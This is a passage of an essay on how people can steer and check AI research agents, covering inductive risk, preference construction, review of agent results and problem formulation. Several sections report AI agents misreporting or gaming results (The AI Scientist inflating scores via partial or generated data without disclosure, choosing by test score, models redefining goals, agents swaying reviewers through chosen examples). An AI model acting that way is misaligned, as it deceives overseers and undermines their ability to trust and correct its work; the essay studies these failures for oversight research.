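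A larger sample also leaves some uncertainty. Douglas shows that scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they accept a theory. Her main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. For the last count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists voted on the slides they disagreed about. Calling every borderline growth harmless could lead to weak regulation, while calling every one a cancer could cause needless expense for industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully remove the problem, because the two highest doses visibly damaged the liver.

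Someone also has to decide which replies in the sycophancy team's transcripts count as giving in to the user. Some are borderline, such as "You may be right, though the sources I know disagree." An agent that counts every such reply as giving in will push the model towards bluntness, while one that counts none will overstate its success. Running more conversations won't settle how to count these replies, because it only produces more of them.

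#### Could the agent just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner claimed, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can serve both, but each can weigh the same probability against the consequences of a mistake in their own case. An agent that followed this advice would give the team the probability that each version is stubborn and let the team choose a version.

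Rudner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that they might be fatal. He also admitted that ordinary science does not work this way, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

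Douglas gives a more practical answer, that a final probability hides the judgments that went into it, so the people who use it cannot correct for them. If the agent has counted every borderline reply as a success, the team will receive a precise but misleading number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that for practical reasons they cannot avoid such judgments. Research agents have a further difficulty because they act on their own findings. An agent that drops one line of work and spends the next day on another has already applied a threshold for how much evidence is enough, whatever probabilities it reports.

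Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that science can set its thresholds by its own standards rather than by the social consequences of error. In their view, a significance test only decides whether a result is real enough to count as evidence, and a theory still has to survive many other checks. They add that bringing in social values would make disputes harder to resolve, because people disagree about those values too. This is a good reason not to let one team's priorities decide whether a theory is true. The argument has less force when the agent is deciding which version of a chat model to keep, since the team has to keep one and will live with the consequences.

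The team can also answer Rudner by stating in the specification how bad each kind of error is. If it wrote that keeping a stubborn version is nine times as bad as discarding a sound one, the agent could work out the cut-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot replace senior reviewers, because judging hypotheses involves social values and the systems do not belong to a research community. But an agent can apply a weighting that people have given it without belonging to one. Inductive risk therefore shows that values affect decisions throughout the work, but not that people have to wait until those decisions arise to form their values. The harder practical problem is that a long project contains thousands of small judgments, and nobody can specify how bad an error would be in each. Rudner recommended that scientists become precise about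 the value judgments they make. For an agent, that would mean recording its thresholds and reporting the ones that changed the result.

This argument applies when the evidence leaves real doubt, one error is worse than the other, and someone will act on the answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) stresses that evidence often fits more than one theory. So the argument covers most empirical work on AI models, including safety tests, where missing a danger and raising a false alarm have very different consequences. It hardly applies to a Lean proof that the kernel has checked, and it is weaker for basic research with no foreseeable use, where the main harm of an error is misleading other researchers.

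### When there is no preference yet

A team can write down its costs only if it knows them. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them. The key finding is that two ways of asking that ought to give the same ranking can give opposite ones. In a classic experiment from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

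- A 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- A 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the first when asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each was worth. If they had arrived with a settled ranking, both questions should have revealed it. Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists when the order of the options depends on which question people are asked.

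The same could happen to the sycophancy team. It might say that one refusal is as bad as two curt replies and then, after reading transcripts from two versions, pick the version that refuses more. If so, the team may have had no single view that it could specify or an agent could infer.

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott argued instead that people do have underlying preferences, which they discover through practice and feedback, and that their first answers to unfamiliar questions are mostly mistakes. Some evidence supports him. In a study published the same year, James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and by the fifth round their prices generally agreed with their choices. If Plott is right, the sycophancy team has a real preference about tone but needs some experience to find it.

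Whether people discover their preferences or construct them, they do so by considering concrete options, and an agent usually produces those options after receiving the goal. The dispute therefore makes little difference to the timing of steering, but it matters more for influence over the result. If people discover their preferences, any fair set of examples should eventually lead the team to the same answer, whereas if they construct them, the answer may depend on which examples they see first. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a later book on this research, note that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. An agent that selects the examples supplies many of those cues.

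Shreya Shankar and colleagues saw something similar in 2024, when they studied nine practitioners building tests for the output of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they start grading. The study was small and used the models of its time, but the drift came from how people judge examples, so better models would not automatically remove it.

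Drift can make a grader's criteria better or worse. A grader who has read fifty bad replies may lower their standards out of fatigue, and a team would be right to hold them to the original rubric. But a grader's scores may also change because they have learned something, such as when they notice for the first time that a reply is accurate but cruel. The team can't tell which has happened from the change in scores alone, so when it revises its criteria, it should also regrade the earlier outputs and check a week later whether it still agrees with the new rule.

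Constructed preferences matter most when the options are unfamiliar and involve several qualities that are hard to compare, such as warmth, honesty and brevity. They matter much less when people already hold firm views. People know without reading sample transcripts that a chat model should not invent medical doses, and a company that runs the same training job every day knows that it wants the job to finish sooner. A project can involve both kinds of value, so the team could ban invented facts at the start and decide on tone after seeing some replies.

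### Building the objective together

If people learn what they want from examples, an agent can show them examples while it works. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) proposed an early version of this idea for surveys that ask what the public would pay to protect nature. They wanted to help people work out their values by dividing a decision into separate qualities and weighing them against each other, instead of asking for a single price. The sycophancy team's scoring rule has the same form, with points for curtness, refusals, cost and understanding.

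*Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to joint work between an expert and an AI agent. The expert begins with a rough aim. The agent searches through possible solutions, moving between broad plans and details, and shows the expert drafts. The expert can choose between the drafts, rank them, edit them or comment on them in ordinary language. The agent uses these responses to update a preference model, a mathematical estimate of how good the expert would consider each possible solution. That estimate guides the next round of search, so the objective and the solution develop together.

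A small calculation shows how little the agent may need to ask. Suppose the sycophancy team has settled everything in its scoring rule except w, the number of points it would subtract for each percentage point of curt replies. From the figures in the running example, the four methods are worth:

- System prompt: 97 − 35w
- Fine-tuning: 81 − 15w
- Activation steering: 63 − 10w
- Reinforcement learning: 54 − 5w

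The system prompt is best if w is below 0.8, fine-tuning if w is between 0.8 and 2.7, and reinforcement learning if w is above 2.7. Activation steering is never best. The agent can show the team replies from the system prompt and from fine-tuning, describe the other drawbacks of each, and ask which the team prefers overall. It can then do the same for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These two choices identify the best method without the team having to put a number on curtness. But the agent must build all three versions before it can ask, which would be practical here but not if each version required a large training run.

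Dutta and colleagues do not recommend this process for simple problems, problems with a full specification that a computer can check, or work that people want to manage themselves while delegating only small pieces. Part of their case rests on the weaknesses of GPT-4 Turbo, which ignored explicit instructions and introduced new errors when it fixed old ones. That part applies much less now because current agents are far more capable. The case for building the objective jointly is less affected, because it depends on what people know about their own wishes rather than on the agent's coding ability.

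The main danger is that the agent may influence the objective it is supposed to serve. Dutta and colleagues note that language models have sometimes redefined a goal they could not reach to make it easier. They suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in any conflict, and that a second agent should alert the user to changes in the objective that the first has not clearly communicated. The second agent would catch a first agent that quietly raised the acceptable caving rate from 10 to 15 percent. It might miss one that showed the team the ten best replies from the method it preferred and the ten worst from another, because the team itself would then change the objective. Drawing the replies at random and hiding which method produced them would make it harder for the agent to sway the team this way.

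Joint construction also uses up the time an agent was meant to save. If the team reads twenty replies for each comparison, it must read forty to settle one weight, and its project has many other open choices. If the agent asked about all of them, the team would be delegating little, so somebody has to decide which choices to ask about. If the agent decides, it needs some idea of what the team would mind before the team has told it.

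## The view that control lies in judging the results

A third view is that people can control an agent by judging its results. On this view, a team can let the agent make every choice without asking, and need not specify a complete goal or help choose the method, as long as it can tell good results from bad and reject the bad ones. People can judge work they could not do themselves, as editors do when they reject novels and grant committees do when they turn down research.

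In the running example, suppose the model will serve people in distress and the agent offers the four methods in order of cost, starting with the system prompt, which is worth 47 points less than the best method. The team reads some replies, finds them too curt and refuses. The agent then offers activation steering, and the team accepts. One refusal has cut the loss from 47 points to 6, without any written instruction about curt replies.

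For judging results to work as a general means of control, people must be able to recognise a bad result, judging must take less effort than doing the work, and a refused result must have no effect. Whoever authorises releases can usually stop a refused result from going further. Whether the first two conditions hold depends on the kind of result.

### When checking is easier than producing

A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and the gap can be far larger for machine-checked proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for the statement to mislead.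 Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, can read those nine lines instead of the 199 pages. Similarly, however long it takes to find a way to speed up code, anyone can confirm the speed-up by running both versions and comparing their times and outputs.

Someone still has to read the nine-line formal statement to check that it faithfully translates the original mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematics written in ordinary language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no program can always detect an unfaithful translation. This result concerns the worst case, and many formal statements are easy for an expert to read.

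The claim that a model is now safe is much harder to check. If the sycophancy agent reports a caving rate of 9 percent, the team can rerun the test, but no single test can establish that the model is safe for people in distress. The team would need to know how the model behaves over weeks of conversation with users unlike anyone on the team, and it cannot put vulnerable people at risk to find out. It has to use substitutes, such as simulated users, and then judge how well the results apply to real people.

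Much ordinary research lies between these cases, and checking it can take more effort than producing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. Length is a poor guide to the effort needed. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

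### How many errors get through

Suppose a team of agents returns 1,000 findings, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in whatever they read. If they read everything, they catch 0.8 × 50 = 40 errors, and 10 remain. If they read 5 percent at random, they see 50 findings, of which 2.5 are wrong on average. They catch 2 of those errors, and 48 remain.

| What reviewers read | Errors caught | Errors left | Share of remaining findings that are wrong |
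|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| A random 5 percent | 2 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Everything | 40 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Everything twice, with independent reviewers | 48 | 2 | 0.2% |

If each finding takes two hours to check, reviewing all 1,000 takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, while checking a sample of 50 takes 100 hours. Checking the sample removes almost no errors from the batch, but it helps the team estimate how many there are. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors and find two in the sample, about 5 percent of the batch is probably wrong. The team can then reject the whole batch or review all of it. However, at that error rate, reviewers would find no errors in about one in eight samples of this size.

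The table also assumes that reviewers never reject sound work. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of the 950 sound findings, a full review loses about 48 of them, more than the number of errors it catches. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is another question of inductive risk.

Reviewers will probably either catch all the errors that share a cause or miss them all. If one faulty test script spoiled all 50 findings and reviewers had an 80 percent chance of recognising the fault, 10 errors would still survive on average, but the team would have a one-in-five chance of keeping all 50. A second reviewer with the same blind spot would not reduce that chance.

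OpenAI's October release of mathematics manuscripts covered 372 problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Within four days, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three others, which Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes to a sign error. These counts include only the errors people had found by then, and 58 percent of the main results had no Lean proof. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, argue that human referees cannot read this much in a reasonable time, so software and AI agents will do most of the checking.

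### What a finished paper leaves out

By refusing results, a team can get at most the best one the agent offers. In the running example, the team can reject other methods until the agent offers reinforcement learning, worth 39 points to people in distress, but it won't get a fifth method worth 60 if the agent doesn't find one. Reviewers also may not know which methods the agent passed over.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied such hidden choices in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training. They asked each system to choose four of 20 test datasets, listed in random order. A reader of the final paper would see only the chosen datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82 percent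 of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest group 47 percent of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18 percent when it could not.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so a valid method should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs and reported a perfect score three times. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

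Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. A test score should serve only as a final check, because using it to choose among many experiments favours those that scored well by chance. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that candidate before the reversal, but picked it 49 percent of the time afterwards.

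Finally, the researchers asked a language model to find such faults in a set of projects, about half of which contained one. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. The systems and the judging model date from 2025, and the researchers planted some of the faults by hand. Current agents and judges may therefore do much better, but even an excellent reader cannot find a fact that a paper omits.

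Giving the judge logs and code did not make it reliable either. It caught 78 percent of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound ones. At those rates, it would catch 39 of the 50 errors among the 1,000 findings but also raise 285 false alarms for people to sort through.

### Where human judgment is the weak point

More information helps only if people can judge it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People can do many fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot say exactly how. The paper warns about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which it calls hard to supervise. It argues that estimating whether a new AI model is safe involves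 several such tasks, so people could approve a dangerous model even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

Sycophancy may be partly the kind of flaw that reviewers miss. People tend to like agreement, which is one reason models learn to flatter them. A reviewer who shares a user's opinion may see nothing wrong with a flattering reply.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward agents for research that reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose reviewers can see 40 of the 50 errors in the earlier calculation, and training removes 35 of those 40. Reviewers of the next batch find only 5 errors, so the work looks far better, but it still contains the 10 errors they can't see. Their catch rate has fallen from 80 percent to 33 percent, though they are just as skilled as before.

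Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden goal.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from sound studies by combining them badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all ten fail when it is, that chance rises to about 10 percent. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

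Science can usually progress despite bad judgment, because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on later correction, because a mistaken approval can put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the error. This problem matters less for failures that people can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on such failures, using public benchmarks and automated audits, but cautions that the results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

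### Judging more than the result

People who favour this view can answer some of these objections by judging the research process as well as the finished paper. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two.

One way to judge an agent's results is to approve a plan first and then compare the logs with it. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a "study contract" that fixes the question, data, measures and expected runs. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24. They gave 18 AI judges study packages with planted faults but without the full approved plans. At least 16 judges noticed most faults that left a contradiction in the package, such as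 unequal budgets for two methods. Only one or two noticed that a required item was missing. The test was small and the researchers wrote the faults themselves, but the result is logical, because an omission may break one plan and be acceptable under another, so nobody can judge it from the package alone.

Reviewers also need to read logs carefully. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers in their papers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A reviewer who searches the logs for such a number will find it and may wrongly conclude that the claim is sound.

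Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, protect against lucky scores. Suppose the sycophancy agent trains thirty copies of a model whose true caving rate is 14 percent, tests each on 100 conversations, and submits the best. That copy will typically score about 7 percent by chance and pass easily. On fresh conversations, its expected rate is 14 percent again, and it will probably fail. But a held-out test that measures only caving will still miss curt replies.

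A second model can repeat the work and catch accidents, such as coding errors, but it protects less against misunderstandings because both models may misread a claim in the same way. Eigner and colleagues therefore do not count agreement between AI systems as evidence that a check addressed the intended claim. They have each checking tool start from the original wording so that it does not copy another tool's mistake.

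Developers can also build systems whose results people can understand. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe programs that design physics experiments no human physicist had found. Some designs worked in the laboratory, but people usually needed weeks to understand why. Krenn's group then built Theseus, an algorithm that represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary part. Physicists could usually understand its solutions at once, and in one case they extended a solution to a more general problem. Theseus works in a narrow field that has a simple, natural representation. In less well-defined fields, developers who reward explanations that people find clear may get ones that are merely persuasive.

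### Is a refusal part of the goal?

Under the scoring rule, activation steering beats the system prompt only if the team subtracts more than 1.36 points for each percentage point of curt replies. If the rest of the rule is right, the team showed that its penalty is above that figure when it refused the system prompt and accepted activation steering. Its paragraph had not mentioned this penalty, so in this case the team was still formulating the problem when it judged the result.

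Eigner and colleagues build this into their procedure. After the first checks, a person reviews how the system interpreted each ambiguous claim. If that is not what they meant, they restate the claim and start a new run. In one trial, the system split an ambiguous claim into two versions, proved one and refuted the other. Only the person responsible for the claim could decide which version mattered.

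Other refusals add nothing to the goal and only enforce a standard the team already had, as when a reviewer rejects a finding because the agent used 20 cases instead of 2,000. This kind of judging gives people control that specifying the goal does not, because an agent can fail to meet even a complete goal. The third view is therefore partly independent of the other two and partly a claim that people can finish writing the goal after they see the results.

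Refining the goal by judging results works best when reviewers explain their refusals. If the team rejects the system prompt without giving a reason, the agent might conclude that the team dislikes curt replies, distrusts prompts or wants a more expensive method. Each wrong guess leads to another attempt. The four methods together cost $2,900, so the team could just afford to see all of them before choosing. When each attempt is a large training run, people have to object to the plan before the run starts.

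## Can a research problem be fully stated before work on it begins?

The three views disagree about how much of a problem people can write down at the start. Rittel and Webber's wicked problems and Schön's architecture lesson suggest that some of it can't be stated until work has begun, but they are only an argument and a single case. Since the 1960s, psychologists and design researchers have gathered more systematic evidence, mostly by giving people a loosely stated task and recording them as they think aloud.

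### Simon's architect

The psychologist Walter Reitman analysed what a composer said aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. Almost the only requirement at the start was that the result be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint because it was incomplete. The composer supplied the rest while working. A fugue needs an exposition, a development and a conclusion. The exposition needs thematic material, and the theme needs a motive to grow from.

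Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, built on this analysis to ask whether computers could handle such tasks. He listed the conditions proposed for a well-structured problem and warned that a problem can meet them to varying degrees. The table below gives his judgments on proving theorems and designing a house, and adds the sycophancy project.

| Condition | Proving a theorem | Designing a house | The sycophancy project |
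|---|---|---|---|
| A definite test for any proposed solution | Yes | No | Only for caving and general knowledge |
| A fixed set of possibilities to search | Yes, if the solver considers only valid formulas | No | No |
| A fixed set of moves | Yes, but the solver may also try steps it can't yet justify | No | No |
| All useful knowledge available in a form fixed beforehand | No | No | No |
| Exact knowledge of what each action will do | Yes | No | No |

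A well-structured problem must also be solvable with a practicable amount of computing. Chess doesn't meet this condition because, although a best move exists in principle, no player can calculate it. Players rely on estimates instead and revise them after each reply. Simon concluded that people rarely encounter well-structured problems in the world, and that they create them by formalising ill-structured ones.

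His main example is an architect who designs a house without copying a standard plan. The architect starts with little more than the size of the family and a budget, and derives a rough floor area. The task also brings to mind other things to settle early, such as the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. Each part then divides into smaller ones. The structure becomes supports, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities become plumbing, heating and wiring. Some requirements first come up when the architect gets to the heating. The system must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, with walls that lose heat at a known rate. This gives the architect a small, well-structured problem, with a test to pass and a list of fuels to choose from. After solving it, the architect turns to another part, which brings its own requirements.

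Simon models this process with two mechanisms that take turns. One solves the current small problem, and the other uses familiar features in the design to retrieve related goals, constraints and options from memory. Each small problem is therefore well structured, although the problem as a whole is not. Simon considered gathering all the relevant knowledge at the outset, but objected that the solver would still have to find the right piece at the right moment. This objection is weaker now because language models can take in far more at once than the programs of 1973, but it still applies.

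When an architect works piece by piece, a later decision may undo an earlier one, and the architect may not notice that the finished house breaks a requirement it once met. The architect may also never think of some requirements. Even the order of work affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade gets a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms, without ever having chosen a style. Similarly, an agent that writes its training examples before its sycophancy test might end up with a model whose manner nobody chose.

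Organisations do much the same thing more openly. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant named the speed, range, weapons and armour they wanted. The naval constructors drew up rough schemes with cost estimates, and the Sea Lords agreed on the general lines. About fourteen departments then helped to settle the details, down to the rowing boats. Their requirements turned out to conflict, so they met to find the compromises that would harm the ship least, and the Board approved the result. The people in charge had three chances to say what they wanted, two of them after seeing designs.

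Both sides of the dispute about research agents can cite Simon. His main conclusion favours leaving everything after the goal to the agent. He found no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that computers would need a new kind of mechanism for the ill-structured ones. He also denied that the real work is over once somebody has formulated a problem. If it were, he and Allen Newell had argued, people facing a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult. But he granted that much of the effort goes into giving problems their structure, and wrote that everything a client tells an architect will still leave the goals "quite incompletely specified".

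Simon wanted to know whether a machine could fill in the missing requirements. For steering, it also matters whose preferences those requirements express. In the heating example, the outdoor minimum of −5°F is a fact about the climate, but the indoor temperature of 70°F is a preference that the architect supplies for the client. A client who likes cool rooms would want a lower temperature, but might never learn that the architect had made a choice.

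### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers to invent a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. Each had at least five years' experience and worked alone for two and a half hours, thinking aloud on camera. They could ask for information sheets on topics such as materials, passengers' opinions and the client's wishes. Five design teachers then scored the concepts from 1 to 10, overall and on qualities such as creativity.

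The designers interpreted the assignment quite differently and kept adjusting it. After 26 minutes, Designer 3 thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that would be out of scope. He remembered that the train already had a waste system, its toilets, and was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the track. He decided to change that too, sketched a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to discuss his new interpretation with the railway company. His design scored 7.6 for creativity, the highest of the nine, and 6.6 overall. Designer 4 expanded the task from a bin to a system that also carried litter off the train. He later dropped the emptying method, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because time was short. His design had the highest overall score, 7.0.

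Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, instead of fixing the problem first. Mary Lou Maher and colleagues had called this process co-evolution. A designer notices a pattern in the problem, uses it to sketch part of a solution, sees the problem differently as a result, and revises the sketch. In their study, designers read in the information sheets that newspapers made up 40 percent of the litter, that cleaners disliked collecting them, and that the railway wanted to recycle. The designers combined these facts into a new idea, which was to keep newspapers out of the bins. They then redefined the task around that idea and checked whether their earlier sketches still fitted.

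All nine designers had the newspaper idea, and all nine thought it was original. So did all 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment. The experiment is therefore limited evidence that a problem can't be fully specified in advance, because if everyone who reads the background material changes the problem in the same way, the client could have read it first and written the change into the brief. Designer 3's plan to replace the toilets is better evidence that some goals emerge only from the work, because it came from his own abandoned idea about a hole in the floor.

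In *Solution driven versus problem driven design* (2006), Kruger and Cross reanalysed the same nine sessions. They sorted the designers' statements into eight activities and grouped the designers by where they put their effort.

| Main focus | Designers | Mean overall score | Range | Mean creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 3 | 5.2 | 3.8–7.0 | 5.1 |
| Generating solutions | 3 | 4.6 | 3.4–6.6 | 5.9 |
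| Using prior knowledge | 2 | 5.1 | 4.6–5.6 | 4.9 |
| Gathering information | 1 | 5.4 | – | 3.4 |

Designers who focused on the problem scored slightly better overall than those who focused on solutions, but the solution-focused designers scored better on creativity. Scores varied far more within each group than between the two, and Designers 3 and 4 were in different groups. Each group is too small for the averages to show whether defining the problem first helps.

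In the reanalysis, only about 6 percent of all switches between activities went directly from work on solutions to work on the problem, although some designers may have returned to the problem after remarks about strategy, which were counted separately. A rare switch can still be decisive, as Designer 3's was. About 26 percent of switches went back and forth between gathering information and identifying requirements, which suggests that the designers found most of their requirements by reading. A client or an agent could do that reading before the design work starts.

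Laboratory sessions may understate these returns, because participants don't build anything or hear from users in two and a half hours. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* studied teams in design practice and found that co-evolution occurred regularly. The team leader often initiated it, and it tended to accompany expressions of uncertainty.

### What clients supply and designers add

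Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli compared design with puzzles. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Goel (1992) describes twelve sessions with architects, mechanical engineers and instructional designers, and four published transcripts of people solving puzzles. He details three of the designers and two of the puzzle solvers. The architect had to design an automated post office for the Berkeley campus from a one-page brief, while the experimenter played the client. The puzzle solvers had to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, knowing only that D was 5.

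Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, includes a breakdown of where the three designers' statements came from.

| Phase of work | Brief | Client | Designer's own knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring the problem | 21% | 25% | 53% | 1% |
| Preliminary design | 0% | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Refinement | 1% | 0% | 96% | 3% |
| Detailed design | 0% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

While the designers were working out what the problem was, 46 percent of their statements came from the brief or the client, but almost none did after that. Statements about the people involved fell from 22 percent in the first phase to 2 percent in the last, and those about the design's purpose fell from 10 percent to almost none.

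This could mean that clients can say what matters early on and then leave the rest to a professional, or that designers replaced the client's preferences with their own. We can't tell from the figures which is right, because the designer's own knowledge includes both facts about heating and a taste for flat roofs. The experimenter also answered questions but never started a conversation, which kept the client's share low.

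Another measure does suggest that the brief left a lot open. Deduction produced 41 percent of the puzzle solvers' statements but only 1.3 percent of the designers'. Goel traces this difference to the constraints on each task. A puzzle's rules are logical, and anyone who breaks them is no longer solving that puzzle. Designers can't waive the laws of nature, but those laws leave many designs possible. Designers also work under social, economic and cultural constraints, which people can renegotiate. For example, an architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing the job.

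The architect in the study tried to renegotiate the problem he was given. He looked down from a ninth-floor balcony at the small triangular site for the post office and asked whether he could go beyond it. The experimenter said no. The architect replied that if a real client brought him only the triangle, he would send back a proposal for the whole space between the buildings, which he considered a better problem.

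### Experts who formulate first

Other studies found that skilled people do much of the work of defining a problem before they start on solutions. VanSickle's *Learning to Reason* describes a study by James Voss and colleagues (1983) that compared experts on Soviet domestic affairs with student novices. Participants were asked to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to say aloud how they would raise productivity. The experts spent about a quarter of their answers working out what the problem was. They reviewed its history and looked for an underlying cause, such as poor technology, that would explain several symptoms. The students did hardly any of this and went straight to remedies such as more fertiliser.

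Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (1976) asked each of 31 art students in Chicago to draw any arrangement of 27 objects provided on a table. Some students handled more objects before drawing, examined them more closely and chose more unusual ones. Art experts judged these students' drawings more original, and about seven years later the same students tended to be doing better as artists. The link was modest, and the exploring may not have caused the success, since committed students might both explore more and persist longer.

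Both studies suggest that formulating a problem carefully is valuable, but neither shows that this has to continue throughout the work. They also provide little evidence about who should do it. The Soviet specialists drew mainly on knowledge of agriculture and politics, which an agent can have. The art students had no client, so whatever interested them was by definition the right problem.

This evidence has limits. The two papers on the litter bin describe the same nine people, and the detailed comparison with puzzles covers five. The researchers chose tasks that left room for interpretation, so their results can't show how common such tasks are. Thinking aloud captures only what people can put into words, and may change how they work. Most importantly, the studies observed designers, who can often satisfy a client in several ways, whereas scientists also have to get the facts right. *How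 experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* comes closer to research. Schraagen recorded people designing an experiment in a field they didn't know and found that experts still coped by dividing the problem into parts, much as Simon's architect did.

### Lavoisier and the program

In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) call a scientific problem easy when researchers already know the inputs, the outputs and the measure of success and only have to search for a good answer, even if that takes a lot of engineering. The hard problem, they say, is to come up with such a problem in the first place, which means deciding both which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must respect.

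Their first case is the discovery of oxygen. When eighteenth-century chemists heated a metal in air, it turned into a powder called a calx. The accepted theory was that the metal lost a substance called phlogiston, but lead became heavier when this happened. In 1986, Donald Rose and Pat Langley described STAHLp, a program that was meant to reproduce the discovery. It started with two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of mercury calx and phlogiston.
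- Mercury calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Together they imply that mercury calx consists of itself, phlogiston and the gas, which is circular. The program traced the error back through its reasoning and searched for the correction that would change the fewest other beliefs. It added the gas to the mercury in the first belief, and in this sense it discovered oxygen's role.

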